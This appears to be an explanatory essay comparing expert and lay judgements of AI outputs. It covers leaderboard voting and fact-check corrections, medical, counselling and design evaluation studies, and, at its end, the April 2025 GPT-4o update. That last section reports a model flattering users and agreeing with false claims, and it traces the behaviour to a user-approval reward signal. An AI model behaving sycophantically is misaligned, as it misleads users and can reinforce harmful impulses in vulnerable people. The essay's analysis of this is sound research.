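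The correction removes the average advantage that goes with a feature, whatever the reason for it. A longer answer may win because it is padded to look thorough or because it includes a step the shorter one left out. The formula attributes both wins to length, so it can penalize a model for being complete. A single γ for the whole leaderboard will also be too small for some kinds of question and too large for others. In the table, length matters more than twice as much for picture descriptions as for homework.

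Style control can only adjust for features that someone has measured. Arena later noticed that newer models sounded more expressive, so it also examined emotional tone and called the correction "sentiment control". Confident wording and flattery could still win votes if none of the measured features captures them. More importantly, adjusting for style can't supply information that voters lacked. If two answers have the same length and formatting but only one is true, the measured style differences are all zero, and a vote for the false answer counts in full.

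### Adding fact-checks to the votes

Arena introduced a more direct remedy in July 2026, an optional leaderboard that combines votes with automated fact-checking. It works in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of battles and extract every claim that can be checked on the web.
2. Have AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true.
3. Average the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win.
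4. Fit one set of ratings to the public votes and the factual results together, with a default weight of 25% for the facts.

On factual accuracy, an answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. A model could therefore score well on accuracy by saying nothing useful, but it would then lose the public vote.

Arena checked about 1.3 million claims from 130,000 text battles and estimated that 87% were true. The models' accuracy scores correlated only weakly with their public preference scores. As the weight on accuracy increased, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models held steady or moved up in the ranking, while Claude and Gemini models held steady or moved down. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

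The 2024 audit left open whether missed factual errors change the order in which models are ranked. LMSYS blamed such errors for much of the gap between the public and its graduate students, but errors missed at random would only have narrowed the distances between models. The newer results suggest that some models make more false statements than their public rank implies, so an expert panel that checked facts might well rank the models differently.

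The fact-checks still can't replace such a panel. Arena argues that AI systems increasingly check facts better than people, but averaging over claims ignores how much each one matters. An answer with nine correct background facts and one dangerous mistake could score higher than an answer with a single claim that is probably true. A specialist would also notice when an answer is accurate but misses the point of the question, which the factual score doesn't measure.

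### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

All of these checks treat the public's standards as fixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this assumption in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models that had not changed, such as dated versions that a company promises not to alter and models whose files anyone can download. Any change in how people voted on the same two models therefore had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site presented the answers.

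For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site, where better models kept appearing, the share rose only from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last. Voters seem to have raised their standards about as fast as the models improved.

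The order of the models was steadier. Chen and colleagues found that when people chose one answer in 2024, they chose the stronger model's 66.5% of the time, with no upward or downward trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points before partly recovering, but that year had only 8% of the study's votes and a small set of models.

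Changes can also cancel out in an average, with the stronger model gaining in some pairs and losing in others. The result is therefore good evidence that voters did not get worse overall at telling strong models from weak ones, but somewhat weaker evidence that every pair kept its order.

Stricter voting can change a leaderboard's scores without changing the order. The ratings in the study count "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the votes in which people pick an answer. If people pick an answer in 70% of battles, the stronger model leads by about 83 points. If they reject both answers more often and pick one in only 56% of battles, the lead shrinks to about 66 points, even though the stronger model still wins two thirds of the votes for an answer.

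Chen and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The increase was still 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question prompts in English, and it persisted between changes to the website. It also persisted among models whose answers kept a stable length, which makes it less likely that the companies had altered how the models ran. The increase does not come only from new people joining, because voters who returned over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also judged the same models more severely the later they arrived. However, the voters' identities are uncertain because the records follow network addresses, which several people may share.

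Nobody can tell from the votes whether people demanded more of an answer or had become better at spotting its faults. The records also don't include the text of the prompts or answers, so people may have asked harder questions in ways that the study's difficulty labels didn't capture.

The date of the ratings matters most to comparisons between experts and the public when raters judge whether an answer is good enough. If a panel assessed a model in 2024 and a crowd had assessed it in 2023, the panel could look stricter because it came later. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation as a reference. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly shift from battles between other models and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

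## Medical answers: clinicians and laypeople

Factual errors that hurried voters miss matter more in medical answers, and patients often lack the knowledge to catch them. Omissions are especially hard to spot. The physicians who rated chatbots for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) had a list of example failures, including one about a parent asking how to manage a child's fever. A clear and sensible answer can still be dangerous if it doesn't mention that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. But a physician can't fully judge the answer either, because only the parent can say whether they understood it.

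### The same answers, rated by physicians and laypeople

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write short replies to 30 random posts from r/AskDocs, a forum for medical questions. Five licensed physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, potential harm, and whether the reply conveyed the right degree of urgency. They also flagged invented facts, but did so only once in 450 ratings. The laypeople scored three other qualities:

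- **Actionability:** whether the advice gives clear steps to take.
- **Ease of understanding:** whether the reply is easy to read and follow.
- **Trustworthiness:** whether it sounds reliable and believable.

| Average score | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Physicians* | | | |
| Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
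| Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Right degree of urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| *Laypeople* | | | |
| Actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Laypeople's trust ratings ranked the three models in the same order as physicians' accuracy scores, and their ratings for ease of understanding ranked them in the opposite order. With so few models, neither result means much. Afolabi and colleagues report that laypeople hardly distinguished between the models. That is true of trust, where the models were only 0.15 points apart, but on actionability the gap was 0.71 points, larger than the physicians' gap of 0.54 on accuracy.

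For each model, the researchers also checked whether physicians and laypeople rated the same replies highly. These are some of the 45 Pearson correlations they calculated, each based on 30 replies. An asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level.

| Laypeople's rating | Physicians' rating | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of understanding | Accuracy | −0.37* | 0.00 | 0.13 |
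| Ease of understanding | Completeness | −0.38* | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Ease of understanding | Logical consistency | 0.41* | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Trustworthiness | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47* |
| Trustworthiness | Completeness | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Trustworthiness | Logical consistency | 0.50* | 0.11 | 0.45* |

Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. This may be because complete medical answers need more qualifications and technical terms, though the study didn't test this. Laypeople trusted Gemini's replies more when physicians considered them more accurate. They also placed more trust in more logical replies from both models, perhaps because people can follow an argument without being able to check its premises.

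### Why the two panels settle so little

Eight of the 45 correlations pass the 5% threshold, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. None would pass a strict correction for the number of tests. The correlation of −0.37 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to −0.01, so the true relationship could be strong or almost nonexistent. The apparent contrast between ChatGPT and Gemini could also be due to chance.

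Noise could also hide agreement between the groups. Afolabi and colleagues put the reliability of the physicians' average scores at 0.49 and the laypeople's at 0.50. The formula for noisy panels implies that, at those reliabilities, two groups with identical views would correlate at only about 0.49, so the many correlations near zero are weak evidence that the groups disagree. The Spearman–Brown formula suggests that raising both reliabilities to 0.75 would take about 16 physicians and 30 laypeople.

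The raters were also a narrow sample. The laypeople averaged about 25 years old and nearly all lived in Europe, and most of the physicians were still in specialist training. Older patients with less education might have found all the replies harder to follow.

The study shows how accuracy relates to readability, but it can't show whether physicians and laypeople would choose different replies, because the two groups answered different questions. Physicians might also have found ChatGPT's most complete replies hard to read, but they weren't asked about readability. A larger study with the same design would have the same limitation.

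### Clinicians' votes on MedArena

On MedArena, clinicians make that choice directly. The site works much like Arena, except that only clinicians can vote. It confirms American users' credentials through Doximity, a professional network, or a national registry of healthcare providers. Clinicians elsewhere must also submit credentials, but the site doesn't verify them.

By 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences among twelve models, as Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *MedArena*. They name Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the top three, in that order. Their tables exclude two models with too few votes, apparently including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined late. The other ten had these Bradley–Terry ratings before and after style control, the correction for length and formatting that Arena also uses:

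| Model | Rating | Rating with style control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1139 | 1093 |
| GPT-4o | 1119 | 1110 |
| Perplexity Sonar Large | 1041 | 1051 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1031 | 1023 |
| o3-mini | 1011 | 1022 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1004 | 995 |
| o1 | 987 | 994 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 976 | 964 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 882 | 932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 810 | 823 |

Much of this order is uncertain. GPT-4o and Sonar Large were the only adjacent models that differed significantly, and that difference only just reached significance. The models are also several generations old, so the ranking is more useful as evidence about clinicians' preferences than as a guide to which model to use.

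Style control swapped the top two models in the table and left the rest in order. When Gemini 2.5 Pro is included, it rises from second to first and Flash Thinking falls from first to third. The gaps between the models' scores changed more than their order. Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank from 257 points to 161, which on the usual scale lowers its predicted win rate against Claude from 81% to 72%.

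Clinicians, like public voters, seem to respond to formatting. If two equally strong models differed by one unit on the rescaled measure of bold text, the model with more bold would win about 65% of the time. Lists had the opposite effect, and the answer with more of them won about 40% of the time. Bold text and lists often appear together, so the two estimates are hard to separate. Preferred answers were typically about 15% longer, but length had no significant effect after controlling for the other features.

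Clinicians explained 153 of their choices. About a third of the explanations concerned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy, and a tenth references and current guidelines. For questions about communicating with patients, clinicians most often cited clarity of presentation. These figures don't show that clinicians value detail above accuracy, because when both answers are correct, clinicians must choose on other grounds. Detail can also be medically important. For example, one clinician preferred an answer because its instructions covered patients with psoriasis.

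In some of the explanations, clinicians point out errors that few laypeople could find. One clinician identified a protein tangle typical of Alzheimer's disease in a microscope image and noticed that one model had described a structure that wasn't there. Another rejected both answers about a different image, partly because one model had mistaken brain tissue for liver.

Wu and colleagues contrast these clinicians with Arena's lay voters but don't compare the two sites' rankings, even for models that appear on both. Any difference in order would be hard to interpret because the questions differ so much. About a third of MedArena's questions concern medical knowledge, another third concern treatment and guidelines, and a fifth describe a case to diagnose. Clinicians also ask for templates for patient notes and letters appealing an insurer's refusal to pay. They spent a median of 55 seconds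 and an average of two and a half minutes on each vote, longer than Arena's visitors typically do.

### Lay trust in inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether laypeople trust answers that physicians consider poor. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers to 150 questions from an online health service. The researchers then selected 30 GPT-3 answers rated high in accuracy, 30 rated low, and 30 answers written by doctors. Ninety-six people each judged ten of these answers without knowing whether GPT-3 or a doctor had written them.

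| Laypeople's judgement | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar and colleagues found that lay participants trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. They call this a danger to the public.

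But an answer could be labelled "low accuracy" even if no physician judged it inaccurate. Each physician answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether an answer was accurate, and three maybes and one yes were enough for the label. Knowing that a machine wrote the answers may also have made the physicians stricter. Three of them also rated the doctors' answers, with the sources visible, and scored the AI answers significantly lower. Six other physicians who didn't know the sources found no significant difference. Some of laypeople's supposed excess trust may therefore reflect physicians' distrust of AI.

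Laypeople did better in *But it sounded confident*, for which Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten replies gave accurate advice and five did not. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale. On average, 75% of participants called an accurate reply accurate, and 23% called an inaccurate one accurate. The inaccurate reply that misled the most participants, 36%, was about a headache with disturbed vision.

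The participants had an advantage over most patients, because they saw three replies about each complaint and could notice when one contradicted the others. The researchers had also asked an AI system to write inaccurate advice, so its errors may have been more obvious than those a chatbot makes when asked for accurate advice. No clinician checked which replies were accurate. The two studies suggest that laypeople notice some errors, but don't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

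*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* reports a study in which a panel of patients rated replies from physicians and a chatbot to messages from cancer patients. The panel trusted both about equally on questions about patient education. But on questions about medical decisions, it gave the chatbot's replies one of the two lowest trust ratings 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies.

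People with different levels of training can also find different numbers of errors and still prefer the same answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators classed as beginner, advanced and expert compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. They found factual errors in 46%, 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers, respectively, but each preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. When one set of answers is that much better, a rater can miss many errors in the other set and still choose correctly.

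Laypeople sometimes reject medical advice for reasons that have little to do with detecting errors. Several participants in an Indian study, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), thought that a medical consultation had little value unless it ended in a prescription. They did not count advice to rest as treatment, and one found a chatbot called Verity "too passive". This looks like a difference in how people weight the criteria, since the participants understood the advice but wanted something else.

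Small samples can make clinicians and laypeople seem to disagree when they may not. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), six clinicians rated the quality and empathy of AI replies, and 30 laypeople rated their satisfaction with them. The clinicians gave their highest scores to replies about endocrinology, and the laypeople gave theirs to replies about cardiology. But the laypeople's average scores were 4.00 for endocrinology and 4.09 for cardiology, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.14, so chance could easily have reversed their order.

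### Therapists and clients on counselling answers

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) found that therapists and the public agreed on which answers were better. The researchers took 90 questions from a public counselling forum, each with a reply by a licensed therapist, and added a reply from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate both replies to three questions each. The raters judged whether a reply was clear, supportive and respectful, whether it answered the question, and whether they liked it overall. The researchers didn't mention AI until the raters had finished.

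Both groups scored the AI replies higher on every question, and the therapists also found them more acceptable from a professional perspective. The therapists' results were less statistically certain, but there were far fewer therapists, so the study doesn't establish whether their preference was weaker.

The researchers had checked that none of the replies contained harmful content. This protected the participants but removed the replies in which therapists would have had the most problems to detect. The therapists' replies came from a message board and may have been less careful than their usual work. The AI replies were also much longer.

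People could like a reply without trusting its source. When asked where they would seek help, 76% of the public preferred a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot even for general mental health information, and 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy. Blind ratings measure the quality of a text but not accountability or other reasons for choosing a person.

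Clinicians and laypeople both tend to favor answers they believe an expert wrote. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 94% of licensed psychologists and psychotherapists preferred the advice they thought an expert had written, whether or not an expert had actually written it. Laypeople in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* gave higher empathy ratings to answers they believed a physician had written.

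### Agreement that reinforces a grievance

A supportive reply may comfort someone who is upset about a colleague, or it may agree that the colleague is a terrible person. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether laypeople notice the second kind, which they call endorsement. It includes accepting the user's account of why something happened, sharing their moral judgement of others, and intensifying their emotions. GPT-5.6 answered each of 30 Reddit posts three times, once in its default style, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Ninety-four laypeople rated the 90 replies, with about three people rating each, and two clinically trained raters assessed 60 of them.

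Raters had to say whether each behaviour was present, so the study measures detection separately from preference. Both trained raters identified 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the laypeople also found 18 of them (60%). The majority found 86% of the instances of soothing and 67% of the attempts to offer another perspective. With only 30 instances of endorsement, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so endorsement may be no harder to notice than an attempt to offer another perspective.

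The trained raters agreed only moderately with one another about endorsement (kappa 0.40), so the standard against which laypeople were measured was uncertain. The kappa between the laypeople's average and the trained raters' average was 0.41, but averaging makes agreement look better, so this doesn't show that laypeople match trained raters.

Laypeople rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a negligible difference. In a larger set of about 9,000 replies, which two AI models assessed, the friend accepted the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings can hide such behaviour. But a 13-point difference might be too small to affect the average rating, even if laypeople cared whether a reply accepted the user's interpretation. A better test would compare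 the ratings of individual replies that accepted it with the ratings of those that didn't. Accepting it can also be appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly.

It is less clear that experts should set the standard for empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* reports that neither training crowd workers nor averaging their ratings made them as reliable as experts. But there was some evidence that the crowd's ratings were closer to the empathy that people seeking support had felt.

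Experts may not share a standard even on safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists had the same instructions and rubric, but their reliability was low, from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight criteria. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and on some criteria their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points out of 5.

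Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Their average score for a reply may not represent what any of them would recommend, and replacing one psychiatrist could change which model appears safest.

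## Images and graphic design: designers and online raters

Professional designers disagree over what makes a good design about as much as psychiatrists with identical instructions disagreed over what makes good care. Yet evaluations of image models tend to treat each group of raters as having a single taste. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes the rankings from public voting sites as the de facto "gold standard" for comparing image models overall. We need to know how far designers agree with one another before we can tell whether they would change those rankings.

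### Two panels of five designers

In *TASTE* (not the music study of the same name), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers judge AI-generated posters, logos, flyers and similar work. The designers came from Contra, a network of independent creative professionals, and had four to ten years of experience. They earned about $90 an hour.

Four image models (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each produced a design for every prompt. A designer compared the four designs in pairs, without knowing which model had made which, and the researchers turned the six choices into a ranking. One panel of five designers worked from briefs about style, and a second panel of five worked from briefs about layout and content. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts.

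The table gives the average Kendall's tau between two raters and the share of pairs they would put in the same order. Two raters choosing at random would agree on 50% of pairs.

| Raters and criterion | Tau | Same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Style panel* | | |
| Overall preference | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
| Quality of typography | 0.119 | 56% |
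| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |
| *Content panel* | | |
| Text as requested | 0.224 | 61% |
| Layout as requested | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference | 0.163 | 58% |
| Colours as requested | 0.144 | 57% |
| *Reference sets* | | |
| Generated images | 0.302 | 65% |
| Films | 0.216 | 61% |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 57% |

The designers' agreement was only slightly better than chance on every criterion. Members of the public agree more about sushi than the designers did about visual hierarchy, typography and colour harmony.

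Zhu and colleagues built the reference sets from existing collections of sushi rankings, film ratings and rankings of photo-style AI images, repeatedly drawing five people and four items to match the size of their own panels. The comparison shows roughly how the panels' agreement compares with that of other groups, but it doesn't show that designers are less consistent judges than the people who ranked the photo-style images. Agreement also depends on the items, because two people are more likely to agree about a good image and a bad one than about two good ones.

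The designers agreed most about whether a design contained the right text in the right places, which they could check against the brief. Separate panels judged style and content, but agreement on overall preference was almost the same within each panel. The difference in agreement between style and content is therefore probably due more to the criteria than to who judged them.

The designers disagreed even on checkable questions, such as whether an image contained elements that the brief hadn't asked for. One designer reported major problems of this kind in 3% of images and another in 26%. Krippendorff's alpha for these flags was only about 0.15. Most of the disagreement was over whether an image had a minor problem or none at all.

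### Individual taste or careless voting

Low agreement could mean that the designers voted carelessly, shared a weak preference, or belonged to camps with different tastes. Zhu and colleagues tested for camps by looking for cycles in the majority's preferences (A over B over C over A). Random rankings would produce a cycle on about 21% of prompts, but the designers' rankings produced one on only 6% to 15%. They concluded that the designers weakly shared an order of preference and were not split into rival camps.

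The test can't support the second half of that conclusion. If three designers share one ranking that favors bold posters and two share another that favors quiet ones, the majority ranking is that of the three and contains no cycles. In each panel, one designer was also repeatedly in the pair that disagreed most, on all five criteria in the style panel and on three of four in the content panel.

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) provides better evidence about individual taste, because 20 designers judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. The designers needed only one year of professional experience. Any two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs on average (kappa 0.25). They agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as logins, cameras and media players (54% to 57%).

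Peng and colleagues then trained software to predict each designer's choices. It did better when trained on that designer's choices alone than on a pooled set 20 times as large. Careless voting wouldn't produce this result, so at least part of the disagreement must come from stable personal preferences.

Thirteen of the designers also explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They often mentioned the same features but valued them differently. Some wanted a calm screen with a few options, while others found such screens underpowered and wanted more functions in view. Some thought light themes looked trustworthy, and others thought dark ones looked premium. GPT-5 sorted the explanations into these categories. Because the pairs were chosen for being contentious, the explanations show what designers disagree about but not how often each disagreement arises.

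### How much depends on who is hired

The five designers split three to two in 47% of the *TASTE* comparisons. In each of these, replacing one designer in the majority with one who disagreed would have reversed the result.

The *DesignPref* figures give a rough idea of how closely two expert panels should match. If a single designer's reliability is 0.25, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of about 0.62 for the average of five designers and about 0.87 for the average of 20. Two separate panels of five should therefore correlate at only about 0.62 on these pairs.

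Agreement between designers and the public can be judged against agreement between two panels of designers. If a public panel correlates with five designers at 0.62, it matches them as well as five other designers would. A very large crowd that shared the average designer's taste should correlate with the panel more strongly, at about √0.62, or 0.79, because the crowd's own errors have mostly cancelled out. For such a crowd, only a correlation clearly below 0.79 would suggest that designers and the public want different things. Researchers with enough experts can measure the baseline directly by splitting them at random into two panels, ranking the systems separately for each, and comparing the rankings.

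Averaging over many prompts makes a ranking of whole systems steadier, but it removes only the chance effects of particular prompts. A designer who always prefers dark, crowded screens will favour whichever model makes them, however many prompts the study uses, so reducing the effect of that preference requires more designers.

The kind of work matters too. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 professionals judge AI-generated adverts, brand images, videos, web pages and apps at three stages: first ideas, mock-ups and final refinements. These professionals also came from Contra, so the study isn't fully independent of *TASTE*. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.2 when five people rank at random. With five raters, the published values correspond to these average rank correlations between two professionals:

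| | First ideas | Mock-ups | Refinements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverts | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Web landing pages | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Agreement among the judges rose for adverts, as they turned to things they could check, such as whether the type was legible, but fell for landing pages. By the last stage, all four models were producing landing pages that worked, and the judges increasingly explained their choices by personal preference. If this pattern holds generally, expert panels will agree less as models improve.

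Hopkins and colleagues report that no model led at all three stages in any field, but their table shows that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image did so for brand images.

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) allows a rough comparison between separate expert panels. Its professional annotators scored 18 image models from 1 to 10, including three that Hopkins and colleagues also tested. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Image (listed as Nano Banana Pro) 8.63, GPT Image 1.5 7.43 and Seedream 4.5 5.50. Hopkins's brand designers ranked the three in the same order at every stage. The professionals who judged adverts put GPT Image 1.5 first for mock-ups and reversed the annotators' order for refinements. Three models are too few to measure agreement between panels, and the prompts differed. Still, someone who compared public votes with only one of these panels could have reported either perfect agreement or total disagreement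 between "experts" and the public, depending on the panel.

The annotators' scores were also far apart, from 8.71 for Nano Banana 2 to 4.49 for FLUX.2 max, although *TASTE*'s designers barely agreed about designs from the same two models. Both findings can be true because the annotators' scores are averages over a thousand prompts for each quality.

### Designers and the public on the same images

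Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked experts and online raters to judge PrefGen, their image system that learns a user's taste from pictures the user has liked and disliked. Raters saw a user's reference pictures and two new images, one from PrefGen and one from a rival system, and chose the new image that suited the user better. The experts were 15 people with experience in visual design and aesthetic evaluation. The online raters were 50 Prolific participants, who made 900 comparisons.

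The experts chose PrefGen more than 63% of the time against each of six rivals. The online raters preferred it by more:

| Rival | Online raters who chose PrefGen |
| --- | --- |
| Bagel | 78.7% |
| EasyRef | 88.0% |
| IP-Adapter | 88.7% |
| StyleAligned | 88.7% |
| InstantStyle | 90.7% |
| ViPer | 97.3% |

Mo and colleagues suggest that online raters judge quickly and rely on obvious cues such as colour, but they didn't test this. Noise alone can't explain the wider margins, because it would have narrowed them. The online raters may have given more weight to what PrefGen does well, or the images they saw may have been easier to tell apart.

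The two groups agreed on the winner, which shows that experts and the public don't always disagree. But this was an easy test, because one system was clearly ahead and nobody compared the six rivals with one another. The results therefore can't show whether the two groups would have ranked the rivals alike. Mo and colleagues also ran both studies to support their own method.

The raters were also judging someone else's taste, which experts do not necessarily do well. In a separate test, ten experts saw a user's likes and dislikes and guessed which of two other images the user preferred. They were right 98.7% of the time for simulated users, whose tastes followed a fixed profile, but only 57.6% of the time for real people.

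Zhu and colleagues tested programs trained to predict which image people will like, which offers an indirect comparison between designers and the public. PickScore, trained on the choices of ordinary users, matched the majority choice of *TASTE*'s designers on 52.2% of pairs. HPSv2.1, trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons, had the highest rate among the programs tested, at 54.3%.

The paper compares these figures with 74.1% for a single designer, which is inflated because each designer's own vote counted towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 68.8% by this method. Comparing each designer with the majority of the other four, and counting a tie as half, gives about 60%. This puts HPSv2.1 about six points behind a designer, rather than 20. Some of the six-point gap may come from the program's own limitations, since it was given only part of each brief.

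*User acceptance of AI-generated cinematic concept art* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared what designers and non-designers value in film concept art, the pictures that establish how a film's world will look. In the study, 384 design professionals and non-designers in China and South Korea rated scenes from a pool of 60 Midjourney images. The researchers tested how strongly four qualities predicted whether a person would accept an image for use in a film. Plausible space and lighting mattered more to non-designers, as did the feeling of being inside the scene. The groups did not differ significantly in how much beauty or storytelling mattered.

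Plausibility counted for less among people trained to notice faulty perspective, perhaps because designers who notice a fault may still accept the image and expect to correct it later. Five experts had also screened the images for consistency, which may have removed the worst faults. The four qualities together explained only 27.5% of the variation in acceptance. The study included only one image model, so there was no ranking to compare.

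### Mixed panels and missing comparisons

For video, the nearest thing to a comparison is *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), which used a seven-person panel to rank six models. The panel had four "domain experts", one of them a co-author, and three outsiders with backgrounds in mathematics, social sciences and visual art. They cast 2,696 blind votes. Google's Veo 3.1 Fast came first and Kling v2.6 Pro second, with the small model Wan 2.1 1.3B far behind in last place.

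Different raters agreed on 66.9% of pairs (alpha 0.27), close to the figure for *DesignPref*'s designers. When the co-author judged all 750 pairs a second time, 89.7% of the verdicts stayed the same. If the others were as consistent, most of the disagreement on the panel came from differences in judgement rather than slips. But only the co-author took the retest, and may have been unusually careful or have remembered some of the videos.

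The published ranking pools all seven raters. Inbasekar and colleagues released the individual votes, so anyone could fit separate rankings for experts and outsiders. Those rankings would be weak evidence about experts in general, because the co-author cast 750 of the experts' 1,049 votes, and the outsider with a background in visual art may know more about composition than some of the experts do.

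Other video studies usually have only one kind of rater. *VGA-Bench* (2026) invited only non-experts to rank its 12 models, because training everyone in a large survey was impractical. *MSAVBench* (2026) had 30 "experts" compare 16 models, but they were AI researchers and professional raters of visual quality, and film-makers might have chosen differently.

Rankings of AI-made interfaces also don't compare designers and the public on the same work. Professional designers cast the votes in *UI-Bench* (2025), which ranks tools that build websites, and in *FigmaEval* (2026), which tests AI agents working in the design program Figma. Design Arena, a public voting site, also covers websites and apps, but it uses its own prompts and systems. Showing the same screens to the site's voters and to two separate panels of designers would reveal whether the public differs from designers more than designers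 differ from one another.

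## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: expert testers and user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in a trial seemed to like it, but some of the company's own expert testers had doubts. OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives a simple example in which a model accepts that 18 − 12 = 5 because the user believes it.

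OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring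 the previous version, which took about a day.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

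The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but the company thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose that two replies to a business plan get these scores:

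| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
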